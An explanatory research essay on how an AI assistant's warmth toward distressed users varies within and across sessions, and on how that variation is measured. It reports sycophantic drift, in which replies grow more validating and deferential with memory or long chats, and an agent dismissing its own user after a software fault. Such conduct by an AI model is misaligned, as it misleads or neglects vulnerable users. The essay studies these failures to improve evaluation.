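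There is also some evidence that drift can make replies colder. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support over up to 15 turns, the scores of one model, Doubao-Pro, slipped slightly as conversations went on. Its replies became noticeably repetitive, and a fifth "that sounds really hard" may well feel colder than the first. Overall, drift in emotional conversations seems more likely to make replies warmer, often too warm, though probably not in every model.

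### What changes between sessions

A new session starts with a fresh context, so the assistant loses whatever manner it had developed in the old one. Some users assume it still remembers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier chats as though the model could still see them. The assistant sometimes corrected the mistake and sometimes went along with it. These users wanted help with code, but someone who had confided in the assistant the night before might make the same assumption with more at stake.

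Lost context does not explain every difference between sessions. *PICon* (2026) asked AI characters the same basic questions again in a new session. Character.AI, a companion service, scored 0.55 for consistency, compared with 0.92 for a system called DeepPersona. The test covered the kind of facts a person might give when introducing themselves, not the character's warmth.

An assistant's tone can change depending on whether it has stored memory of the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared replies from nine models with and without a short description of the user, a reasonable stand-in for memory. For each quality measured, an LLM judge picked which of the two replies showed more of it, so picking each version 50% of the time would mean no difference.

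| The reply written with the user description showed more | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The description made replies more validating in most of the models, though two showed no such effect on the advice questions. On those questions, it also made the models more willing to challenge the user's view of the problem. But *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies with memory used more deferential and agreeing language, while replies without it were more neutral or factual. Its prompt asked for personalised, engaging replies, which may explain part of the difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles increased agreement with the user in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.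 A user may get a plainer reply than usual when memory is switched off or the system fails to retrieve their stored notes.

A different system prompt can have a far larger effect. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Because of a fault, the software sent Paul's persona instructions only when the session began. Whenever it resumed the session, it kept the conversation history but dropped the instructions. In a reconstruction where automated check-ins preceded the user's message, 37 of 40 sessions without the instructions failed in some way, compared with none of 20 with them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When a user objected, one reply dismissed the message as "Still a conversation between [the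 user] and Paul — not for me".

In 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a person came just before the instructions disappeared, the agent never treated Paul as somebody else. Putting the instructions back restored the persona in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. Because this was a custom agent, the fault does not show how often ordinary chat apps lose their instructions.

A different model may also answer, because the company has updated its product or re-routed a sensitive conversation. The separate regions that Ko and Geiping found suggest that a switch could change both the assistant's manner at the start of a conversation and the manner it tends towards later.

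### The contrast after a reset

If an assistant's replies grow warmer over a long evening and the next session starts from the default, the user sees a sudden drop in warmth. As an invented example, suppose the typical reply scores 6 out of 10 for warmth at the start of a session and climbs slowly to 9, with individual scores varying randomly around the typical score with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a drop of 3 points or more between two consecutive replies late in the evening would happen about once in 60 times. Between the last reply of that evening and the first of the next session, it would happen half the time.

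This can happen without any fault in the assistant. A score of 6 may be perfectly kind, and the previous session also began there. But the score rose over dozens of replies, so the user may barely have noticed the change until it dropped all at once. For the person whose sister cancelled, the drop could come on the second evening, when they write that she has cancelled again and the reply opens with practical advice.

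A user's attachment carries over between sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt slightly closer to a model with each session, at much the same rate whether or not it had memory. Users also seem to notice whether a companion is consistent. In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 14 participants remarked on a companion's stable personality and tone, while users of comparison versions described forgetfulness or abrupt shifts in topic and emotion.

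The size of the drop in real products is unknown. Kwok and colleagues followed their effects for only four turns within one conversation, and none of the drift studies above compared the warmth of the last reply in one session with that of the first reply in the next. Memory might make the drop smaller, since even a short description of the user tends to make replies more validating. It could also make the drop larger if it carries over only a note about risk. Unlike a drop due to chance, one caused by the reset would tend to recur whenever the user opened a new session after a long, intimate one.

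## How much does warmth vary, and how is the variation measured?

When researchers rerun the same emotional conversation, an assistant's scores for empathy and related qualities usually seem to change by less than a point on a ten-point scale. But the most relevant studies ran each conversation only five times, so they could easily have missed an occasional cold reply. None of them scored the warmth of many replies to a single message.

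### Splitting the variance

To measure how much an assistant's warmth varies, a researcher sends it the same message many times, has people or an LLM judge score the warmth of each reply, and calculates the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) or the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If the test uses many different messages, the scores may also vary with the topic and the length of the conversation. A message about a bereavement may get a warmer reply than a question about sleep, and either may get a warmer reply after an hour's conversation than at the start.

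The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, separates these sources:

total variance = variance between messages + variance between sessions for the same message + variance between runs of the same message in the same session

"Session" here means everything that comes with the message, such as the earlier conversation and any stored memory. Suppose a researcher sends two messages in two contexts, twice each, and gets these invented scores:

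| Message | Context | Scores of two runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister cancelled on me again" | New session | 6, 8 | 7 |
| "My sister cancelled on me again" | After an hour's conversation | 8, 10 | 9 |
| "I keep waking up at 3 a.m." | New session | 3, 5 | 4 |
| "I keep waking up at 3 a.m." | After an hour's conversation | 5, 7 | 6 |

The two messages average 8 and 5, each 1.5 from the overall average of 6.5, so the variance between messages is 1.5², or 2.25. Each context's average is 1 point above or below its message's average, and each run is 1 point above or below its context's average, so contexts and runs each add a variance of 1. The total variance is 4.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1. But a user who sends the same message in the same context faces a standard deviation of only 1, so using 2.1 to measure the assistant's unsteadiness would overstate it about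 twofold.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar three-part split for right and wrong answers, with the wording of the question in place of the session. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation into two parts, differences between questions and differences caused by sampling. Real estimates also need a correction that the invented example omits, because an average over five runs still contains a fifth of the variance between runs, which can look like a difference between messages.

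Because users rarely send exactly the same words twice, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, or consistency across runs of one prompt, from perturbation stability, or consistency when irrelevant details change. The user would experience both kinds of variation as the assistant's mood. An assistant might reply consistently to "My sister cancelled on me again" and still be noticeably cooler to "sister bailed again lol".

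Researchers often report the share of the total variance that comes from repeated runs under the same conditions, but this share can mislead because it also depends on how much the conditions differ. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD traits, 50 times under each set of conditions. Differences between conversations under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the variance, because the assigned personas differed so much. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), sampling accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were and 34% in how many it produced. Adding very different messages to a test would shrink the share from repeated runs, even if replies to each message varied as much as before. For warmth, the standard deviation across repeated runs, in points,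 is probably more useful.

The intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability, has the same weakness because it also compares the differences between cases with the total variation. It can still show when a model becomes less steady on the same set of cases. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three small models estimate 111 people's anxiety and depression from transcripts of their speech, three times each. With accurate transcripts, Llama-3.1-8B's depression scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between runs. When speech-recognition software got about 10% of the words wrong, the figure fell to 0.38. The other two models stayed steady. The study tested numerical estimates rather than replies, but it is a reason to test warmth with messages that contain errors as well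 as clean ones.

### Why the coldest replies matter more than the average

One very cold reply may hurt a user who is sensitive to rejection, however kind the other replies are. A test therefore needs to define "cold". The lowest empathy level in the rubric of *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) would serve fairly well. It describes a reply that is "cold, perfunctory, or misunderstands the user's emotion" and could leave the user feeling ignored or hurt.

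If each reply has the same independent probability p of being cold, then for a user who receives n replies:

chance of at least one cold reply = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Thirty replies might be one long evening, and 210 a month at seven a day.

| Cold replies | Chance of at least one in 30 replies | Chance of at least one in 210 replies | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 19% | about 3,000 |
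| 1% | 26% | 88% | about 300 |
| 5% | 79% | over 99.9% | about 60 |

If 1% of replies are cold, running a message five times has only about a 5% chance of producing at least one cold reply. A researcher who saw five kind replies would therefore have learned almost nothing about the risk.

In practice, the rate of cold replies will differ between messages and users. Suppose a tenth of users write in a way that gets cold replies 10% of the time, and nobody else ever gets one. The overall rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of users would get at least one cold reply in 30, instead of the 26% expected if the rate were the same for everyone. Those users would get three on average, so the harm would be concentrated in a smaller group. If these were the most distressed users, an average over all users would badly understate the problem.

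The standard deviation doesn't show whether an assistant occasionally gives cold replies either. An assistant whose replies score about 8.06 for warmth in 99% of cases and 2 in the remaining 1% has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Another assistant could have the same average and standard deviation but never give a cold reply, with every score between 7 and 9.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises most studies of repeated prompting for reporting rates of instability without estimating how many incidents to expect at realistic volumes of use. At a rate of 0.1%, for example, a million replies to distressed users would include about a thousand cold ones.

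Estimating a very low rate by ordinary sampling takes a great many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. The researchers alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that version, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. The same method might work for coldness. If an altered model gave curt replies 20% of the time, and each of those replies was 40 times as likely from it as from the original, the original's rate would be 20% ÷ 40, or 0.5%. An outside researcher could do this only with an open model, because the method requires access to activations and probabilities.

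*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each of many queries produces an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This method seems well suited to studying warmth, since a few kinds of message may well account for most of the cold replies. However, the researchers tested it on dangerous behaviours, such as helping with chemical synthesis, and not on tone.

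### Empathy scores for three OpenAI models

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) comes closest to measuring variation in warmth. The study set out to test the complaint, made by users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist designed 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten fixed user messages. The invented users include a lonely retiree becoming dependent on the assistant and a 17-year-old who self-harms.

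GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were each run five times on every scenario at temperature 1, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including empathy, which was defined as attunement to the user's emotions, validation, and reflection of how the user feels. This definition is close to warmth.

| Model | Empathy: average | Empathy: standard deviation | Crisis detection: average | Crisis detection: standard deviation |
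|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 0.73 | 8.41 | 2.26 |
| o4-mini | 8.80 | 0.81 | 8.93 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 0.63 | 9.20 | 1.03 |

The differences in average empathy were small enough to be due to chance. In the mental health scenarios alone, they were statistically significant, but the two newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, the opposite of what users had complained about.

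Each standard deviation covers 70 conversations, five runs of each of 14 scenarios. It therefore combines differences between scenarios with differences between runs, and doesn't measure how much the reply to one message varies. The typical spread between runs of one scenario can't be much larger than these figures and may be a good deal smaller.

The figures also don't show variation within conversations, because Keeman and Keeman averaged the ten replies in each conversation before comparing them. If nine replies scored 9 and one scored 2, the conversation would average 8.3, which is within one standard deviation of the average for all three models, even though the user might remember the low-scoring reply for weeks.

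Keeman and Keeman also tested whether some models' scores varied more than others'. They found significant differences for crisis detection, factual reliability and the overall score, but reported none for empathy, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.63 may be due to chance.

The evidence of variation between runs is clearer for crisis detection. In the scenario with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 at the second and third messages, with a standard deviation of 3.3 across runs, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. The user's messages were identical each time, so the difference must have started with chance. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8 in that scenario. These scores aren't evidence about warmth, because a reply can miss a crisis and still be very kind.

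Several features of the study may have made the empathy scores look better or steadier than they would be in ordinary use. The system prompt told the models to be warm. The scores cluster near the top of the scale, with a median of 9 for every model, which leaves little room for differences. The first author founded the company that develops and operates the scoring tool, and nobody had yet checked the tool's scores against those of human experts.

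The researchers also used the models through OpenAI's programming interface, not the ChatGPT app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that, across several chatbots, 24.8% of replies through programming interfaces to the highest-risk questions about suicide were direct answers, compared with 4.6% of replies in the apps. If apps change how directly an assistant answers, they may change its tone too.

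### Did variability make GPT-4o loved?

Keeman and Keeman argue that GPT-4o's variability helps explain why its users felt so strongly about it. They draw on the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. On this account, GPT-4o occasionally produced a strikingly perceptive reply, which users remembered while forgetting the mediocre ones, whereas GPT-5-mini felt mechanical because it was reliably good but never surprising. If this is right, making an assistant steadier would remove some of what people like about it.

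The data give this argument little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied the most, although users showed no comparable affection for it. Keeman and Keeman answer that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, so few people talked to it for company. That is plausible, but it means the theory can't be tested by comparing these three models. An average of 8.7 out of 10 also leaves little room for memorable peaks.

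GPT-4o was also the most consistently cautious of the three models about giving advice, and the paper's second explanation is that users may have taken this steady restraint as a sign of care. The paper therefore attributes people's affection for GPT-4o partly to unpredictability and partly to predictability. Both could be true of different qualities, but the study included no users who could confirm either explanation.

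Keeman and Keeman hold that a model that always scores 8 is better for a vulnerable user than one that averages 8 but sometimes scores 0.

### Repeated runs in EMPATH

A newer benchmark, *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), measured the spread between runs directly. One model played a person seeking help, another acted as the assistant, and a third judged the whole transcript on up to 19 qualities, such as crisis detection, cultural sensitivity and whether the assistant fostered dependence. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each went through the full set of tests five times in Mexican Spanish, with the same personas and instructions for the simulated user.

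For each quality, Chacón Sartori calculated the standard deviation over the five runs and then took the median across qualities. The median was 0.43 for Claude, 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for some qualities varied far more. Claude was the steadiest of the three, but its score for providing suitable crisis resources had a standard deviation of 3.0 and ranged from 2, when the person got almost nothing, to 10, when the person got a nearly complete referral.

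Repetition also showed that some low scores were due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in its first conversation but averaged 9.4 over the five later runs. Claude's score for referring users to professionals rose from 6 to an average of 9.3. Other low scores persisted, such as Claude's for clinical appropriateness, which averaged 6.5.

One scenario shows how the variation could affect a user. An older man mentions that his father beat him as a child, then changes the subject to the cost of his medication. GPT-5.5 helped with the cost and didn't bring up the abuse. DeepSeek returned to the beatings several replies later and speculated about his childhood home. Its tone was gentle and therapeutic, so a judge asked only about warmth might have scored the reply highly. Over ten runs, DeepSeek's score for avoiding this kind of intrusion ranged from 3 to 9, and it was 5 or lower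 in three of them.

These figures do not isolate the assistant's variability, because the simulated user improvises and can write different messages in each run. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), for example, two generations of the same simulated patient fell into different categories of depression severity about a third of the time. If the user sounded more desperate in one EMPATH run than in another, an assistant ought to reply differently. Keeman and Keeman's fixed messages avoid this problem but make the conversation less natural.

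Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the figures are coarse.

The 19 qualities don't include warmth. The closest is whether the assistant's empathy is genuine rather than manipulative, and GPT-5.5 averaged only 5.2 on it. A reply could lose points for being too effusive, so a low score doesn't indicate coldness.

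### Evidence that AI empathy is uniform

There is evidence that AI replies to distressed people are very similar, which any claim that an assistant's warmth varies a lot has to account for. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified ten tactics that people use to express empathy, including validating a feeling, paraphrasing the problem, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. They labelled these tactics in replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support, and checked whether they tended to appear in the same order.

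Most AI replies followed one template. They opened by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes after an expression of sympathy, then gave advice and information, with more reassurance along the way. In the first study, 83–90% of replies from three models fitted this template, compared with 40% of replies from people with a background in psychology. In a second study with newer models, 60–83% of AI replies fitted it, compared with 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. Raters in the first study also found the AI replies more empathic, scoring them about 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the human replies.

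This is good evidence against extreme variation in ordinary replies. The cool reply to the message about the sister departs from the template by opening with a general fact about why people cancel plans. If the pattern holds for current assistants, replies like that should be a minority.

Exceptions to the template may still be too common. In the second study, 4–11% of the AI replies, depending on the model, were classified as containing no validation. A reply can be kind without validating anything, and the automatic classifier may have missed some validation. Even so, a strong template can coexist with a fair number of exceptions. The prompt also asked for an "appropriate and empathic" reply of 100 to 150 words, which probably made the replies more alike than usual.

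Gueorguieva and colleagues compared replies to many different posts, but the variation that matters here is between replies to the same message. Two replies can also use the same tactics in the same order but differ in warmth. For example, "That sounds hard. Have you tried calling her?" fits the template but is rather brisk.

The comparison with humans also doesn't show that a friend is less steady than an assistant. The human replies came from many writers, each with a personal style, while a lonely user usually talks to one friend or one assistant at a time. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that GPT-5-mini's survey answers varied between runs only about 12% as much as the answers of real people who matched the same description, but the human variation was between different people. Comparing an assistant with a friend would require measuring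 how much one person's replies vary from day to day.

Uniformity could even make an occasional cold reply more hurtful. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations and say people may come to expect it. A user who has received fifty replies that open with sympathy may be more likely to notice when the next one goes straight to advice.

### What an LLM judge can miss

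Measuring rare cold replies takes thousands of scores, so researchers usually rely on an LLM judge. These judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least when choosing between two replies. In *HEART* (2026), models and humans picked the same reply as more supportive in 78.7% of comparisons, and pairs of humans did so in 79.5%. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that models were much more reliable than crowdworkers and generally did well on the questions on which experts agreed.

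Comparing two runs of one model is harder, because the replies tend to be similar. In HEART's ambiguous cases, agreement between models and humans dropped to 61.3%, and when they disagreed, the models tended to prefer warm but generic phrases. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) found that two judges ranked doctors' replies against AI replies similarly, but disagreed more when both replies came from AI. A judge may therefore detect a clearly cold reply but often miss the small changes that make up most of the variation.

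Judges can also be too lenient. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, examined the cases where a Gemini judge and human raters differed most. The judge had given full marks to polite, accurate replies that the human raters scored much lower. The cool reply about the sister is polite and accurate, so a judge like this might well miss its coolness.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the same 48 replies on two occasions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99. But it rated 81% of the replies as more appropriate than experts did. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated scores shows only that one judge with one prompt is repeatable, and that a different judge or prompt might give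 different scores.

The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were more polite than GPT-4o's according to a Gemini judge, but less polite according to a Claude judge. Judges can also be biased for or against their own replies. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude scored each other's emotional empathy at about 2.34, but GPT scored its own replies higher, at 2.68, and Claude scored its own lower, at 2.08.

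Chacón Sartori tried to reduce the judge's leniency by replacing the general 1–10 scale with five pass-or-fail questions for each quality, such as whether the assistant acknowledged the person's distress within a turn or two. The average score over the same 57 conversations fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude moved ahead of GPT-5.5. The questions are easier to check, but each is worth two points, so a single borderline answer can make a model look less steady.

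A second judge from another company scored the same 57 conversations on the original scale. The two judges differed by 0.70 points on average, about as much as the typical spread between runs. Some of that gap arose because the second judge consistently gave lower scores, which doesn't affect the measured spread. For example, deducting half a point from every reply would leave the spread unchanged. Inconsistent errors, however, increase it. A researcher can estimate their size by having the judge score the same reply several times, then subtract the variance of those scores from the variance between runs.

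Small judging errors matter much more when counting rare cold replies. If 1% of replies were cold, and a judge caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would flag about 2.8% of all replies, nearly three times the true rate. Fewer than a third of the flagged replies would be cold. Before anyone relied on the count, people would need to read the flagged replies and a sample of the rest to see what the judge had missed.

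Human ratings of warmth are also imperfect. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), models and human raters agreed least about emotional reactions, the part of empathy closest to warmth, and the human raters also agreed relatively poorly with each other about them. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) agreed well about how soothing a reply was, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but scored only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Warmth can probably be scored fairly reliably if the rubric names features a reader can point to in the text.

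A rubric for a related quality can't replace one for warmth. *FIGS* tested a deliberately cold persona, which told a person worried about being ignored at work, "Stop treating your appearance as the main explanation". The persona's replies did extremely well on an existing sycophancy test because they didn't flatter users, but 56.5% failed a separate check for whether they validated the user's feelings appropriately.

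Users may also not notice a difference that a judge can detect. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some participants rated the least empathetic of three coaching chatbots as the most empathetic, although its replies had scored significantly lower on every measure of empathy. A one-point drop on a rubric might therefore affect some users a lot and others not at all.

### The missing measurement

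No published study appears to have scored the warmth of hundreds of replies to the same distressed message. Anthropic has measured something close to warmth by placing Claude's replies on an axis from emotional warmth to rigor. According to The Decoder, the analysis drew on 309,815 conversations from May 2026, across three models and 20 languages. Because each conversation was different, the data can show whether one model is warmer than another, but not how much of the variation is due to chance.

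Other researchers have repeated prompts often enough to measure variation, but they did not measure warmth. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked each model 300 times how close to others a person would feel after doing badly on a test. The models rated an emotion and did not try to comfort anyone. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an experiment by McBain and colleagues in which three chatbots answered 30 questions about suicide 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always gave a direct answer to the questions with the lowest risk. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly, which, like the stability of refusals, is not a measure of how kindly it answered.

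That experiment produced 9,000 replies. With the same number, a researcher could test ten distressed messages in three contexts, such as a new session, a long conversation and a session with stored memory, running each combination 300 times. The researcher could then separate the effects of the message, the context and random variation, and would have at least a 95% chance of seeing any kind of cold reply that occurs in at least 1% of runs of a given combination.

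## Do people take a cooler reply as rejection?

Some people readily take an ambiguous response from another person as rejection, and even a computer game can leave players feeling shut out. It is much less certain that a cooler reply from a chatbot has the same effect. In most of the experiments, somebody ignored the participants or left them out, whereas an assistant with a cool tone still answers.

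### Rejection sensitivity

Downey and Feldman (1996), in *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, describe rejection-sensitive people as those who anxiously expect rejection, readily perceive it and overreact to it. In their theory, children whose parents often reject their needs learn to expect and dread rejection. As adults they watch for it, so they see it in behaviour that other people would find unremarkable.

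Their questionnaire lists 18 situations in which a person asks for something, such as a big favour from a friend. For each one, respondents rate from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to say yes. The score for one situation is:

anxiety × (7 − expected likelihood of acceptance)

The overall score is the average of the 18 scores. A person who rates anxiety at 5 and the likelihood of acceptance at 2 scores 25, while someone equally anxious who rates acceptance at 6 scores only 5. Among 584 students, the average was 9.7, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Scores four months apart correlated at 0.78, so the trait seems fairly stable. Confiding in an assistant isn't on the list, but it is a similar kind of request, since the user shows a need and waits for the response.

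Downey and Feldman then invited 47 of the students to a laboratory. Each had a friendly ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex, who was secretly working for the researchers. The students expected a second, shorter conversation, but the experimenter told some of them that the other person did not want to continue, without giving a reason. She told the rest that there wasn't enough time. Before the first conversation and after the news, the students rated how rejected, hurt or disliked they felt, on a scale from 0 to 3.

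The unexplained withdrawal hurt sensitive students most. In the researchers' fitted model:

extra rise in felt rejection = 0.06 × sensitivity score − 0.26

"Extra" means compared with students who heard that time had run out. The formula gives about 0.1 for a score of 6, 0.3 for 10 and 0.7 for 16. There was no such pattern for anxiety, anger or depression. Sensitive students tended to look for a mistake they had made, and one recalled, "I felt so badly, I wondered what I had done wrong". A less sensitive student had thought "maybe she was in a rush".

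Sensitivity made no difference among the students who heard that time was short, so expecting rejection was not enough to produce the feeling. It also took an event that could pass for rejection and had no innocent explanation. A cool reply from an assistant comes without an innocent explanation, because the user can't tell from the text that chance produced it. But a brisk paragraph about why people cancel plans is a much weaker sign of rejection than a person's refusal to go on talking to you.

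The experiment also can't show whether the drop in friendliness hurt more than a stranger who was cool all along would have, because every student had a pleasant conversation first.

In another study, Downey and Feldman followed 73 students who began a romantic relationship after filling in the questionnaire. Those with higher scores were more likely to see hurtful intent when their new partner behaved insensitively. The partner's behaviour can't have caused the high scores, because the students filled in the questionnaire first.

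### Exclusion by computers and robots

Much of the laboratory evidence on exclusion comes from Cyberball, a simple computer game. The participant tosses a ball on screen with two other players, both secretly controlled by the software. Included participants get about a third of the tosses, and excluded participants get perhaps 5–10%. Participants then rate their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. Exclusion typically lowers all four ratings.

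Most versions let participants believe that the other players are people. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) looked for a form of exclusion too trivial to hurt. In their first experiment, participants who believed they were playing against a computer found exclusion about as unpleasant as those who believed they were playing with people. In the second, they told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script, so nobody had chosen to leave them out. Exclusion still hurt to a similar degree. Zadro and colleagues conclude that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

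This is probably the best evidence that understanding the software, including how sampling works, doesn't protect a user from feeling hurt by a cooler reply.

Later work suggests that the distress of being excluded may be fairly mild. Rubo and Munsch (2024), in *Social stress in an interaction with artificial agents in virtual reality*, did not mislead their 80 students into thinking that the other players were human. Each student played one round with equal throws and one in which the agents stopped throwing to them after the first ten. Exclusion moderately increased the stress that students reported and worsened their mood, but it did not change the objective signs measured, such as heart rate and pupil size. Reported stress was substantially more strongly associated with the students' existing levels of anxiety, depression and similar problems than with exclusion. A distressed user might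 therefore feel bad during a conversation for reasons largely unrelated to the assistant's tone, and researchers without a comparison group could easily attribute the feeling to the tone.

People can feel excluded even by robots that don't look human. In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) built a table-top version of the game with two robots, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. Twelve adults received 4 of the 39 tosses, twelve received 13, an equal share, and twelve received 29. Those who received 4 reported less belonging, control and meaning than those who received 13, though their self-esteem was not significantly lower. Erel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a robot told people after a game of Connect 4 that it didn't want to play with them again. Their self-esteem dropped compared with that of people the robot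 had not rejected.

Studies disagree about whether being excluded by a robot or by a human hurts more. In *Who ignores you matters* (Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier, 2026), 117 participants considered a factory co-worker who either included or ignored them. The co-worker was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Being ignored threatened participants' needs most when the co-worker was human and least when it was an industrial robot. In *How Dare You, iCub?* (Cocchella, Mongile and colleagues, 2026), 62 participants each played a game in which a humanoid robot and a person both left them out, and then one of the two partly let them back in. Participants felt worse when the robot kept excluding them completely than when the person did. The design may have contributed to this, since participants could compare the robot with a human who had just relented.

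Except in the Connect 4 experiment, where the robot rejected people outright, the researchers varied how often others included the participant. *Ostracism via virtual chat room* (Donate, Marques and colleagues, 2017) replaced the ball with written conversation, but still excluded people by sending them fewer messages. An assistant answers every message, so it doesn't exclude its user in this way. Cyberball has no player who throws the ball every time but without much enthusiasm, which would be the nearest equivalent to a cooler reply.

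There may also be a level below which people don't notice exclusion at all. Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, had a humanoid robot called Ameca hold mock job interviews with 35 students in groups of five. The robot's gaze software decided whom it would question, and some students got much less attention than others. The researchers measured this as:

exclusion = 1 − (questions and responses directed to the student ÷ total for the group)

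An equal share would give 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. Students' feeling of being ignored began to rise steeply at about 0.89, where they received roughly half of an equal share of the attention. Less attention was associated with lower satisfaction of psychological needs, and feeling ignored mediated that link. If tone works similarly, small dips in warmth would do no harm and an occasional large one would do most of it. The estimate of the turning point is uncertain, however, because each group heard only eight questions and 35 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

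### Do people make allowances for machines?

A sceptic would reply that people know a program has no opinion of them. They blame a curt answer on a glitch or get annoyed with the company that made the product, and neither reaction is the same as feeling rejected.

The first of these has decent support. Participants in the factory study read exclusion by a human as personal, such as a sign of dislike, and exclusion by a robot as a mechanical or programming problem. In the mock interviews, 22 of the 35 students thought that where they stood had influenced the robot most. They were largely right, since position was the only significant predictor of how much attention a student received. Seven students pointed to the content of their answers instead. The interviews were in German, which the students were still learning, and Arlinghaus and colleagues suggest that anxiety about speaking a foreign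 language may have played a part. Most people, then, did not take the robot's behaviour personally, but a minority thought the fault lay in what they had said.

It also seems plausible that users would blame the company for a cool reply. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users complained to OpenAI. But the company is obviously responsible for withdrawing a model, and it usually announces the decision. A single cool reply comes from the assistant in the middle of a conversation about the user's life, with no sign that anyone else is responsible. Even if blaming the company spared the user's self-esteem, their anger could discourage them from seeking help from the assistant again.

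The sceptic still has to explain why exclusion hurt participants in *How low can you go?* even when they knew a script was responsible. The temporal need-threat model, the theory behind most of these experiments, may partly explain this. It distinguishes an immediate, automatic hurt from a later stage in which people reflect on what happened and start to recover. Knowing the cause would help mainly in the later stage. A user who blames the software might be hurt only briefly, while one who concludes "even the AI is tired of me" might still be upset the next day.

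How human the machine seems probably matters as well. In the factory study, seeing the co-worker as human-like increased both the satisfaction of being included and the threat of being ignored. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with a robot called Pepper, which sometimes made conversational mistakes. People were more suspicious of its errors when it was expressive. According to IMPO's summary of the same research, identical errors seemed mechanical when the robot showed no emotion, but like breaches of social rules when it did. People may make fewer allowances for a warm assistant because its kindness encourages them to treat it as a person.

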